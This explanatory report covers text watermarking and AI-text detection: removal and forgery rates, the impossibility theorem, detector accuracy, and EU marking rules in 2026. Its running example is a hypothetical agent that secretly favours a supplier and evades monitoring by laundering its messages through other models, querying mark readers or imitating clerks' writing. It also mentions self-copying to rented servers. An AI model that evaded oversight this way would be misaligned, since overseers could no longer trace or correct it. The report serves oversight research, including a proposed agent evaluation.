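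Longer texts and stronger marks survive better. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested answers of about 360 tokens, also at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Replacing 10% of the words removed the mark from only 1.5% of answers under Aaronson's rule, but from 6.7% under a version that splits the signal between two keys to make repeated answers more varied. A company therefore has to trade off durable marks against varied answers.

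Rewriting the whole text is far more damaging. In the same study, it removed 70% of the marks under Aaronson's rule, 82% with two keys, and 90% with a green list. The rewriting models in both studies had about 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop.

Anthropic has published no comparable figures for Claude. Search Engine Journal reports that the company says light editing probably won't fully remove Claude's mark but a complete rewrite will. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that a developer has already released a tool that he says removes the mark. Milis and colleagues looked at the tool and judged its effective part equivalent to the ordinary rewriting they had tested.

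### What a rewritten text may still reveal

Rewriting a text can leave a faint trace of its mark, which may become detectable when many of an agent's texts are pooled. In Meta's test, the detector flagged 5% of the rewritten textGrain answers, compared with the 0.1% it would have flagged by chance. If every answer kept an equal trace, the average score would be about 1.4 standard deviations above chance. Pooling ten such answers would raise the score to about 4.6 standard deviations, and the detector would find the mark about 93% of the time.

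That estimate is probably too optimistic. The 5% may be answers that the rewriting model hardly changed. If so, the other 95% would add little evidence, however many the reader pooled. Sander and colleagues did not test rewritten answers in groups.

The limits also depend on the scheme. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee calculate how much of a very long text can lose its mark before the rest becomes undetectable to any reader. textGrain and Aaronson's rule have the same limit in text with plenty of free choice, but different limits in predictable text. For 10,000 tokens in which the most likely token has a probability of about 90%, textGrain needs very roughly 10% of the marked positions to survive, while Aaronson's rule needs about 3%. But the usual test for Aaronson's rule, which sums the scores, can't reach that limit, so the reader would need a better one.

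Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a watermark test that checks for an excess of high scores at several thresholds and works without an estimate of how much of the text someone edited. When the share of edited tokens is fixed, the test's miss rate falls with text length as fast as any test's can. It can't recover a watermark signal that rewriting has destroyed.

### The impossibility theorem

These tests leave open whether a better scheme could survive rewriting. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, no scheme can produce a strong mark. They call a mark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase it without seriously harming the quality of the text.

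The theorem assumes that the attacker can judge whether a changed text is still a good answer to the prompt. It also assumes that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes lead from any good answer to a typical one. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the mark works.

The furniture maker's Friday summary, which could take millions of equally good forms, illustrates the proof. Suppose the attacker repeatedly makes small random changes to the summary and discards any that make it worse. After enough changes, the summary is almost independent of the original. The attacker never uses the key, so the reader is no more likely to flag the final version than a good summary written without the key. A reader with a false positive rate of 1% would flag it about 1% of the time.

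A developer can't solve this problem by making the detector more sensitive. A detector that flagged most good versions of the summary would still flag it after the random changes, but it would also flag most summaries that people wrote themselves.

Zhang and colleagues also used an attack of this kind to remove the marks of three text schemes, including the green list, with only minor loss of quality.

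How often the assumptions hold is disputed. Judging a text is usually easier than writing it, and Zhang and colleagues expect their assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. The assumptions are most plausible for ordinary prose. A small model can safely rephrase a delivery notice, but it might fail to detect that changing "may" to "shall" in a contract creates an obligation, or that a reworded step in a proof no longer follows. For such texts, an attacker may need a rewriting model almost as good as the one that wrote the text. An attacker who has such a model without a watermark could have used it to write the text in the first place.

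The theorem also doesn't rule out marks that survive limited editing or take time and skill to remove. Srinivasan thinks it is realistic to make evasion harder, so that most text from popular models remains identifiable, but expects marks to be of limited use when the stakes are high. Checking an agent for hidden motives could be one such use.

### What the positive results guarantee

Other researchers have proved that marks can survive particular kinds of damage. Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, use one fixed green list for the whole text instead of drawing a new list at each position, so changing a word affects only that word's colour.

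In the earlier green-list example, 130 of 200 tokens were green, and the reader needed 117 to detect the mark. Thirteen substitutions could remove at most 13 green tokens, so the reader would still detect the mark whichever tokens were replaced. If each list depended on the preceding three tokens, one substitution could affect four positions, and detection would be guaranteed only up to three substitutions.

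The benefit is larger for random edits. The same calculation predicts that if the passages in OpenAI's test had carried an equally strong mark that did not depend on preceding tokens, the detection rate would be about 85% with 10% of words replaced and 68% with 25% replaced. But a fixed list makes the same words more common in everything the model writes, so somebody who collects enough of its text can work out which words those are. The guarantee covers only a limited number of edits, so it doesn't contradict the theorem of Zhang and colleagues.

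In 2023 the cryptographers Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir pursued a different goal and constructed an undetectable mark. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can distinguish the marked model from the original, however many answers they collect. This is stronger than the "distortion-free" guarantee, under which repeated answers to one prompt may still be suspiciously alike.

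One watermarking scheme makes its mark undetectable to anyone without a secret key. A detector with the key can find the mark in any unbroken stretch of output where the model had enough freedom in choosing its words. The mark therefore survives when somebody copies one long paragraph from a report, but scattered edits can remove it by leaving no stretch long enough.

In 2024, Christ and Gunn addressed scattered edits with pseudorandom error-correcting codes. An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it even if some symbols are wrong. Their codes also look like random bits to anyone without the key. The sampler biases its choices toward such a string of bits, and the reader checks whether the text is closer to a valid string than it would be by chance.

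The redundancy covers bits the sampler gets wrong when the model has almost no choice of word, and bits that later edits corrupt or remove. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the resulting mark is undetectable and survives both cropping and random edits that replace or delete a small enough fixed share of the text. But a model that rewrites a text doesn't make errors at random, and its changes can easily exceed any such share.

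*Is Text Watermarking a lost cause?* concludes that making a mark robust also makes it much less efficient, meaning that it needs more text. The scheme by Fairoze and colleagues prevents forgery by embedding a digital signature that anyone can check. But Milis and colleagues explain that this mark can be read only if one continuous span of text survives unchanged. They know of no cryptographic mark that is robust, fast and publicly checkable at once.

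### Marks in the parameters and open-weight models

All the deployed marks discussed so far come from the sampler, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave such a mark out.

A developer could instead build the mark into the parameters, so that the model is more likely to produce certain words whichever sampler is used. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* describes a scheme that makes small secret changes to the parameters. Anyone who knows the changes can detect their effect in the model's output.

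The scheme comes with a proof that an attacker can't remove the mark without degrading the text, but the proof assumes the attacker has limited knowledge of what high-quality text looks like. Without such a limit, the attacker could ignore the marked model and train a new one. The experiments used two older open-weight models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B. In the strongest attack considered, the detection rate fell to 50% only when text quality had fallen to zero on a scale of 100.

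That result is impressive against an attacker who has only the marked model. But attackers today can download many other capable models, which can produce plenty of good text. An attacker could also leave the parameters alone and rewrite each output. Zhang and colleagues' theorem applies whether the mark came from the sampler or the parameters.

If a mark is in a model's published parameters, the provider also can't change its key in copies that people have already downloaded. If somebody learns to forge a mark that the sampler adds, the provider can switch to a new key the same day.

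Open-weight models matter even to a company that publishes none, because a person or an agent can use them to write unmarked text or to rewrite text from a marked model. A law that required marks in all future open-weight models would make better unmarked models scarcer over time, but existing unmarked models would still be good enough to rewrite an email.

### Who would have to remove the mark

An ordinary user of a hosted model can't switch off a mark that the provider applies by default, but can easily change the text afterwards. In 2024, OpenAI said that an earlier version of its mark worked well after small changes such as paraphrasing but poorly after translation or rewriting by a different model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector, but won't release it for now* (2024), OpenAI called bypassing it "trivial". Many users will also remove marks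 by accident, for example when a clerk shortens the agent's draft and rewrites its opening.

Someone who steals a model's parameters can run the model without the sampler that adds the mark, and so can an AI that has copied itself to a rented server. Only a mark in the parameters could identify their text.

An agent on the provider's servers is in a weaker position because it can't change the sampler. But its model supplies the probabilities the sampler uses, so it might weaken its own mark by writing very predictably. No public experiment seems to have tested whether a model can do this deliberately while still writing useful text.

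The agent's more realistic option is to have another model reword its message. An agent that can browse the web may be able to reach a chatbot, and one that can run code may be able to download a small open-weight model. The agent would also satisfy the assumptions of the impossibility theorem more easily than many human attackers, because it knows what its message has to achieve and can check whether the new wording still achieves it.

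But to do any of this, the agent must send its draft to another program and collect the result, and the software that carries out its commands can record both steps. A student who rewrites an essay at home leaves no such record with the provider. An agent's rewriting may be easier to notice in the log than the missing mark is in the text. If the company blocks access to other models and to unapproved downloads, the agent cannot use the method that worked best in the tests.

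The agent also can't tell whether it has removed a mark unless it can query a mark reader. Milis and colleagues found that, with Aaronson's rule, a yes-or-no answer from the reader raised the success rate of removal by rewriting from 70% to 81%. Attackers also changed less of the text because they knew when to stop. A score for every token raised the success rate to almost 100%. With those scores, changing just 10% of the words removed 72% of the marks, compared with 1.5% without them.

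### Forged marks

A forged mark can do more harm than a missing one, because it implicates somebody who had nothing to do with the text. In the earlier example of the unknown trade association, a forger could make the emails against Birch test positive for Claude. Anthropic would find no matching account in its records, and would then have to persuade the furniture makers that its logs were complete and the mark was forged.

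Researchers at ETH Zürich showed in 2024 that forging green-list marks was practical. They compared answers from marked models with ordinary text to estimate which words the key favoured. MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024) reports that, across five such schemes, they forged the mark about 80% of the time and removed it about 85% of the time.

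Such estimates work less well when the keyed numbers depend on more preceding tokens, because each extra token multiplies the number of combinations the forger has to learn about. In tests by Milis and colleagues, an attack of this kind forged the mark on most texts when the numbers depended on two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when they depended on three.

A mark is also easier to destroy when it depends on more preceding tokens. Sander and colleagues compared their usual setting of three tokens with a mix of six keys that used between two and ten. Both detected over 90% of unedited 200-token answers. After random changes to 12% of the tokens, the usual setting detected 58% and the mix 33%.

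One advantage of the mix is that the reader can compare the keys to estimate how much of a text somebody has changed, because edits first damage the keys that use many preceding tokens. Across 1,000 answers with 12% of their tokens replaced, the estimate was 11.7%. Estimates from single answers were much less reliable, with a median of about 6%.

Some misuse requires no knowledge of the key, because a mark that survives light editing also survives a small edit that reverses the meaning. If the furniture maker's agent writes a long email accepting Birch's offer and somebody inserts "not" in the decisive sentence, the mark will almost certainly still be there. The robustness that helps investigators trace a text therefore also lets somebody attribute a statement to a system that never made it. A digital signature would no longer verify after that one insertion, which is a reason to use a signature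 as well as a mark.

Access to a watermark detector makes forgery easier only if the detector's output is detailed enough. In tests by Milis and colleagues, forgery succeeded at close to the chance rate when the detector gave only a yes-or-no answer, but on up to 79% of texts with a green-list mark when it gave a score for every token.

Milis and colleagues propose a compromise in which the provider uses two keys and publishes a detector for only one. A forger who works with the public detector strengthens that key's half of the signal and leaves the other unchanged. The provider has both keys and can test for this imbalance. In their experiments, almost all the best forgeries passed the public test, but the private tests caught most of them. Forgers who anticipated the private tests and tried to keep the imbalance small did better, with up to 45% of their texts passing every test.

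That is still too many for a mark to serve as the only evidence against a company or an agent. The provider's log is the natural second source in a dispute, because only genuine marked text should have a matching entry.

### A test with agents

In all these experiments, researchers or their scripts changed the text, so the results don't show how often an agent would try to remove its mark, or whether it could do so unnoticed during ordinary work. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would make it easier for outsiders to test both.

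A suitable test would give agents realistic jobs with a marked model, such as handling the furniture maker's email for a month. In half of the runs, the agent would have a reason to keep some messages from being traced, for instance because it had been secretly favouring Alder and an audit was coming. In the other half, the agent would do the same job without that reason, to show how many marks normal editing removes. The testers would also give some agents access to an unmarked model and some access to a mark reader.

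An agent that leaves its mark in place may not care about it, or may not know how to remove it. To tell these apart, the testers would also do separate runs in which they instruct some agents to make their messages untraceable, and would see how far those agents got with each set of tools.

For every run, the testers would measure how many marks the detector still found at a fixed false positive rate, separately for long emails, short replies and code. They would also check whether the altered messages still achieved their purpose, and whether an overseer who saw only the log noticed the removal. They would need many runs, because even if no agent removed its mark in 300 runs, the true removal rate could still be about 1%. Agents that recognised the test might also behave better than they would in real use.

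If agents instructed to remove their marks could do so without another model and without leaving a trace in the log, a mark would be little use against an agent that wanted to avoid it. If they succeeded only with an outside model, and their use of it appeared in the log, the mark could remain a useful check as long as the company controlled which tools its agents could reach.

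## How well machine text is recognised without a mark

On the open web, a missing watermark is informative only if another test can distinguish human text from machine text that has lost its watermark or never had one. AI-text detectors are designed to do this from the wording alone.

### How detectors work

Some detectors rely on perplexity, since machine text tends to be more predictable to a language model than human text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the simplest version, which scores a text with an open-weight model, Llama 3 8B. Suppose the model assigns four successive words in an email probabilities of 80%, 50%, 80% and 50%. Their perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, is about 1.6. Four words in another email, with probabilities of 20%, 50%, 80% and 5%, have a perplexity of about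 4. A detector with a threshold of 2.5 would classify the first email as machine-written and the second as human-written, although a real test needs far more than four words.

A variation called DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies of a text and compares their probabilities with the original's. It relies on the idea that a model's own text tends to sit near a peak of probability, so most changes make it less likely (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023, *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*).

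Other detectors are classifiers trained on pairs of human and machine texts. To match a human restaurant review, the developer might ask a language model for a review of the same length about a similar meal. Without this matching, the classifier will learn the wrong difference. ChatGPT tended to write longer answers than people did, and *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) warns that a detector trained on unmatched texts may flag human writing just because it is long. Pangram trains its classifier on close pairs. It also searches for human texts that are hard to classify, and credits this step with reducing false positives.

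Since 2026, a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt has been able to do the same job. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave 72 models the same prompt and a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly judged whether a human or an AI had written the prose 55% of the time, GPT-5.2 75% and Claude Fable 5.2 94%.

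None of these methods needs the provider's cooperation. A detector's developer can buy sample texts from any commercial model or generate them with an open-weight one, and can measure predictability with a downloaded model. But without a deliberately embedded signal to find, the detector depends on patterns of style, which vary with the subject and the writer and can change when a company releases a new model.

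### The detectors of 2023

OpenAI released a classifier on 31 January 2023. On a set of difficult English texts, it flagged 26% of the machine-written ones and 9% of the human-written ones, according to OpenAI figures quoted in The FPS Review's *OpenAI Shelves AI Classifier for “Low Rate of Accuracy”*. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of just under 3, so it would raise a 10% suspicion that a text was machine-written to about 24%. OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July because of its low accuracy, according to a note added to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023).

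That spring, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) reported a more harmful kind of error. The study ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of the essays as machine-written, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the same detectors were nearly perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

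The false positives were largely due to low perplexity, because people who write in a second language often use a smaller and more predictable vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average false positive rate fell to under 12%. Schnell (2026) notes in *Who Wrote This?* that, ironically, the essays looked more human after a machine had helped with them.

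Later studies are more favourable to detectors, at least for essays. Schnell cites researchers who built detectors for Graduate Record Examination essays and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, used commercial detectors on applications to an American master's programme and found no evidence of more false positives among international applicants or those who had taken an English test. The 2023 figure is therefore a poor guide to today's leading detectors, but it still shows what can go wrong when a detector treats predictable writing as machine writing.

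### Independent tests in 2025 and 2026

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching sets written by each of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, later tested the detector versions available in June 2026. It used 495 passages of about 500 words, written before 2022 by 99 established authors, and machine text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

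| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts wrongly flagged, Jabarian and Imas | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Machine texts detected, Jabarian and Imas | 97–99% | 97–100% | 63–97% |
| Human texts wrongly flagged, Epoch AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Machine texts detected, simple prompt, Epoch AI | 100% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Machine texts detected, imitation of an author, Epoch AI | 90% | 89% | 82% |

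The ranges show how much Jabarian and Imas's results varied with the model that wrote the text. Their figures in the table use a fixed threshold of 0.5 on each detector's 0-to-1 scale.

Desai and colleagues ran a larger test, on 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Among 9,687 human texts in English, Pangram's detector flagged none and a prompted Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each detected 97% of the fully machine-written texts. One member of the team works at Pangram, but Jabarian and Imas, as well as Epoch AI, obtained similar results for the company's detector.

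These are the best detectors, and others are far worse. An older open-source classifier in the test by Jabarian and Imas flagged 95% of human texts as AI-written at the same threshold. *Who Writes What* (2025) shows that the error rate also depends heavily on the threshold. GLTR, an open-source tool, flagged over 99% of human texts at a threshold of 0.5 but only 0.05% at 0.95. A percentage from an unnamed "AI detector" is therefore almost useless.

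Even good detectors disagree about texts of unknown origin. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as machine-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled as machine-written and GPTZero as human-written.

Vendors tend to report lower false positive rates than independent studies do. In *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, Pangram claims a rate of 0.004% for academic essays. Isley and colleagues checked this on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT was available. Each applicant submitted five essays, and Pangram labelled at least one as machine-written for about 0.3% of applicants. That is roughly 0.06% of essays, about 15 times the company's figure but still under one in a thousand. If "mixed"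 verdicts are included, the rate rises to between 1.4% and 2.8% of essays, depending on the year.

### Short, edited and disguised text

Detectors, like watermark readers, do worse on short texts. Jabarian and Imas tested passages under 50 words separately. GPTZero missed up to 20% of the machine-written blogs and reviews, and its false positive rate rose to about 3% for some genres. Pangram missed at most 7% of the same blogs and reviews and wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human texts. Originality.ai did not score some of the passages because they were too short.

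Detectors can also flag human text that a model has only lightly edited. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) used Llama 2, an older open-weight model, to make extremely minor improvements to human texts. Pangram flagged 43% of the edited texts and GPTZero flagged 65%.

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with 642 abstracts of academic papers. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals from 2013 to 2015. After Gemini 3 Flash reworded those abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%.

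Such a flag is correct if the furniture maker wants to know whether a model has processed an email, but it may mislead if the firm wants to know who decided what the email should say, because the clerk could have written every sentence before asking a model to polish it. Claude's watermark differs because light proofreading leaves almost no mark.

People can also disguise machine text with "humanizers", programs that reword it to evade detectors. The evidence conflicts on how well they work. Jabarian and Imas used StealthGPT in 2025 and found that Pangram still detected nearly all of the longer texts, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres. Karr and colleagues used Undetectable AI in 2026, and neither detector flagged more than 4% of the reworded machine-written abstracts. The studies used different humanizers, types of text and detector versions, so they don't show which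 of these caused the different results. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the reworded abstracts kept their meaning.

An agent may be able to avoid detection without a humanizer by imitating a particular person's writing. Epoch AI gave each model five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. Pangram had detected every text written from a simple prompt, but it missed 10% of the imitations, including 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Gemini wrote. The furniture maker's agent has years of emails from the clerks in the mailbox and could use them to imitate the clerks' style.

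### The theoretical limit and the reply

Epoch AI's imitation test is a small example of a general limit on detection. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) proves that even the best possible detector gets worse as the probabilities of machine text approach those of human text. The theorem measures how close they are by the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any set of texts. TV is 0 if people and the model write every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both.

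Detection quality is the probability that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human one, so guessing achieves 0.5. The theorem says that no detector can exceed

1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.2, the limit is 0.68. Schnell expresses the same constraint as an error rate. If human and machine texts are equally common, no detector can have an average error below (1 − TV)/2.

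Suppose that, in the weather sentence from earlier, the model writes "overcast" 80% of the time and "grey" 20%, while people write "overcast" 70% of the time and "grey" 30%. The distance is 0.1, so the lowest possible error is 45%. The best strategy is to attribute "overcast" to the model and "grey" to a person. This misclassifies 20% of the model's sentences and 70% of people's, an average of 45%.

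Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a detector can often look at more than one text. As the number of independent samples grows, the total variation distance (TV) between the human and machine collections approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided the sources differ at all. In the weather example, a detector that counts "overcast" would be wrong about 12% of the time with 100 independent choices and about 1% with 400. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance requires about four times as many samples.

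The theorem and the reply are compatible. The theorem limits how well a detector can perform on a given amount of text, and the reply shows how that limit changes with more text. Neither measures how much the writing of current models differs from that of people. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but the best detectors have improved too, so text from the better models can evidently still be distinguished from human text. The imitation results suggest that the difference is smaller when a model tries to sound like a particular person.

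The reply suits a social media account with hundreds of posts, which is the example Chakraborty and colleagues use. It helps less with a single essay, or with an agent that only needs to send one misleading email. The posts must also come from the same source. If a clerk and an agent share an account, their pooled messages may not resemble the writing of either.

More text can also make a wrong answer more certain. Schnell stresses that human writing has no single distribution, because a lawyer, a novelist and a schoolchild choose words differently. Suppose one clerk writes "overcast" 80% of the time, as the model does. The detector would wrongly flag her 80% of the time after one choice and about 99% of the time after 400, because more emails only add evidence that she doesn't write like the average person.

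### False alarms when machine text is rare

As with mark readers, a larger share of a detector's flags are wrong when there is less machine text to find. In the earlier forum example, a mark reader found no mark in 802 of 1,000 long comments. People had written 693 of these, and models had written the other 109. Suppose the forum now runs GPTZero on the 802 comments, with the false positive rate of 0.71% that Jabarian and Imas measured and a detection rate of 97%, near the bottom of their range. Compare this with a larger forum where models wrote only 100 of 100,000 unmarked comments:

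| | Forum with much machine text | Forum with little machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked comments by people | 693 | 99,900 |
| Unmarked comments by models | 109 | 100 |
| People wrongly flagged | 5 | 709 |
| Machine comments flagged | 106 | 97 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 4% | 88% |

The detector would be valuable on the smaller forum and would mostly accuse innocent people on the larger one.

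A detector with no observed false positives doesn't entirely solve this. Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.15% would have about a 5% chance of flagging none either. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 150 people on the larger forum, more than the number of machine comments it could find. The 9,687 texts in the study by Desai and colleagues lower this upper estimate to about 0.03%, or 30 people, if the forum's comments resemble those texts.

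An even smaller share of the flagged comments would come from agents with hidden motives, because many of the correctly flagged ones would come from people who had used a chatbot to correct their grammar.

### Messages, code comments and logs

The evaluations described here used essays, reviews, news, fiction, academic writing and similar texts. None measured detection rates on the messages, code comments or logs that AI agents write at work. Pangram claims a false positive rate of 0.0% on code documentation, but that rate covers only documentation written by people, so it doesn't measure how many of an agent's code comments the detector would catch.

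Detectors may be less accurate on such text for several reasons. Many of an agent's messages are shorter than 50 words. A clerk's reminder about a missing certificate can look much like an agent's, since both follow a template. Karr and colleagues also found that abstracts with more numbers and symbols received slightly lower scores, which suggests that detectors might miss technical text more often. Detectors trained on pairs of human and language-model text may give an arbitrary score to a log from ordinary software, which is neither.

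In a channel where only agents should write, knowing which company's model wrote a message would be more useful than knowing that a machine wrote it, because it could reveal that another company's model had replaced the expected one. Desai and colleagues tested attribution by company on stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. With no key and no list of candidates, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For the other eight companies it was right only 20% of the time, and it attributed nearly all texts by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Claude.

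If the furniture maker's agent runs on Claude and somebody replaces it with GPT, this method might therefore reveal the change from a few long emails. It would probably miss a switch to Kimi K3. It would probably also miss a switch to another recent Claude model, because Opus 5.5 never named the exact model when the text came from one of the 24 released in 2026. Nobody seems to have published a test of this method on business email.

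### Whether a detector can recognise intent

None of these evaluations tested whether a detector can distinguish texts by their writer's motives. The texts were labelled by source, such as "human", "machine" or the name of a company, and the detectors' scores measure only how well they identified that source. As with a mark, correctly identifying the source of the Friday summary would make the manager neither more nor less suspicious of it.

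Desai and colleagues asked models to judge separately who wrote a text's prose and who decided what it should say. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about who supplied the ideas 97% of the time on a sample of 860 documents. The hardest cases were stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as a model's in 98% of these, while Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%.

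This could in principle help an investigator tell whether a person dictated the content of a suspicious email or the agent came up with it. But the label would be the same whether the agent chose the content because it favours Alder or because it was trying to write an accurate summary.

A direct test would need pairs of texts by the same agent on the same task, one written with a hidden aim and one without, matched for length and subject. If a detector scored the two texts in each pair differently, the testers would still have to check whether it had learned something general about hidden aims or only that these summaries praised one supplier more than the other.

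## Which outputs are marked in 2026, and who can check them

An overseer can use a watermark only if the agent's output carries one and somebody can read it. In 2026, European law requires marks on some texts. AI companies decide which other texts to mark and who may use the tools that read their marks.

### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it, and to offer a way to detect the mark. The rule took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the chatbots in use that summer had this extra time. Infostart reports in *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket*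 (2026) that the duty has applied to every provider on the EU market since 2 December. A breach can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act does not explain how to mark text, but the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* does. Six independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in June 2026. According to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), the Commission has accepted the Code as adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures, while other companies must show that their own methods satisfy the Act.

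The Code generally requires at least two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that providers must watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens. The first draft required internal logs "where necessary", but the final version made them optional. This is a loss for overseeing agents, because a log covers the short messages that a watermark misses.

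The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt program code from marking. The exemption covers anything in a programming or query language that a computer is meant to execute, along with comments integral to it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

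Article 50 also applies to free and open-source systems, but it covers systems such as chatbots and does not explicitly cover the models inside them. The European Commission only encourages developers who publish a model alone to build in a mark. An agent looking for an unmarked model to reword its messages will therefore still find new ones that are legal.

### How the rules treat agents

The European Commission applies the marking duty to text, images, audio and video that agents produce for people. It excludes agents' reasoning, their web requests and browser actions, and messages between agents that software processes automatically and no person sees.

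Whether the furniture maker's Friday report needs a mark depends on its form. A prose summary of the suppliers' offers needs one if it is longer than 200 tokens, because the guidelines require marks on AI-generated summaries. A table of prices probably doesn't, since the guidelines exclude internal systems that only extract and structure data. Output that only reproduces, selects or ranks existing content, such as a forwarded quote, is also exempt. Much of the agent's favouritism towards Alder would therefore be in output that nobody has to mark.

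Business documents also have a narrow exception. The text must be strictly technical, only a limited group of professionals within the organisation may see it, and safeguards must keep it from leaving the company. A comparison of timber suppliers is probably not technical enough.

Article 50(1), a separate rule, may be more useful to people who deal with agents. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an agent that handles correspondence or negotiates contracts must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Birch might see a label at the top of each email. An invisible watermark does not satisfy this rule. The Commission also suggests verifiable credentials for agents, which the EU's digital identity wallets could store. Birch would learn more about whom it was dealing with from a label and a credential than from a watermark, even in a one-line message.

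### The purpose of the law

The European Commission wants these rules to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, large-scale manipulation and fraud by helping people recognise AI-generated content. The stated purposes do not include detecting hidden motives. They could include reducing deception by an agent, but the remedy is to tell the reader that a machine produced the text. The marking requirement does not depend on what the machine was trying to achieve.

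The guidelines also specify that marking focuses on how content was made, "not on who created the content", and that information about the creator should not be processed for this purpose. This is an obstacle to giving each account its own key or writing an account number into the watermark, one of which would be needed to link accounts that secretly work on the same project.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to reduce that risk. The European Commission notes that marking at the level of the model may, where appropriate, be one of their measures, but it does not explain which risks a mark would reduce. A provider that wanted to use its watermark to trace runaway agents could perhaps cite this passage, but the passage does not require providers to trace agents this way.

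### The providers' rollouts

Anthropic marks text worldwide because, it says, it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark to one region. It began with models released since August, has been adding older ones, and now lists 19 models with a text watermark. The mark also covers text that customers generate through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

OpenAI could have marked text much earlier. Tweakers' *OpenAI heeft tool om AI-teksten van watermerk te voorzien* cites a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had had a watermarking tool ready for a year and had debated releasing it for two. OpenAI was concerned about losing users and that the mark was easy to evade. TechRadar's *OpenAI has an AI text detector but doesn't want to release it* quotes one of OpenAI's examples of evasion, in which a user asks the model to insert a special character between each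 word and the next, then deletes the characters. This works against schemes that compute their numbers from the preceding tokens, because deleting the characters changes which tokens precede every word.

OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a language that isn't their own. That is a serious objection to watermarking a student's essay or a job application, but a much weaker one to watermarking text from a company's agents, which the company may want to identify anyway.

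OpenAI endorsed the Code in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before Article 50 took effect, and said it was working on provenance measures for text. It announced textGrain on 5 October. The mark became active in ChatGPT in November, according to Clubic's *L’UE impose un marquage pour les contenus générés par IA*, which cites *Le Monde*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
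|---|---|---|
| Scheme | A version of SynthID-Text | textGrain |
| Chatbot and coding agent | Marked worldwide | Marked for users in the EU |
| API, through which customers connect their own software | Marked on supported models | Unmarked unless the customer turns the mark on, for some models |
| Who can use the mark reader for text | Eligible organisations, in a private preview | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

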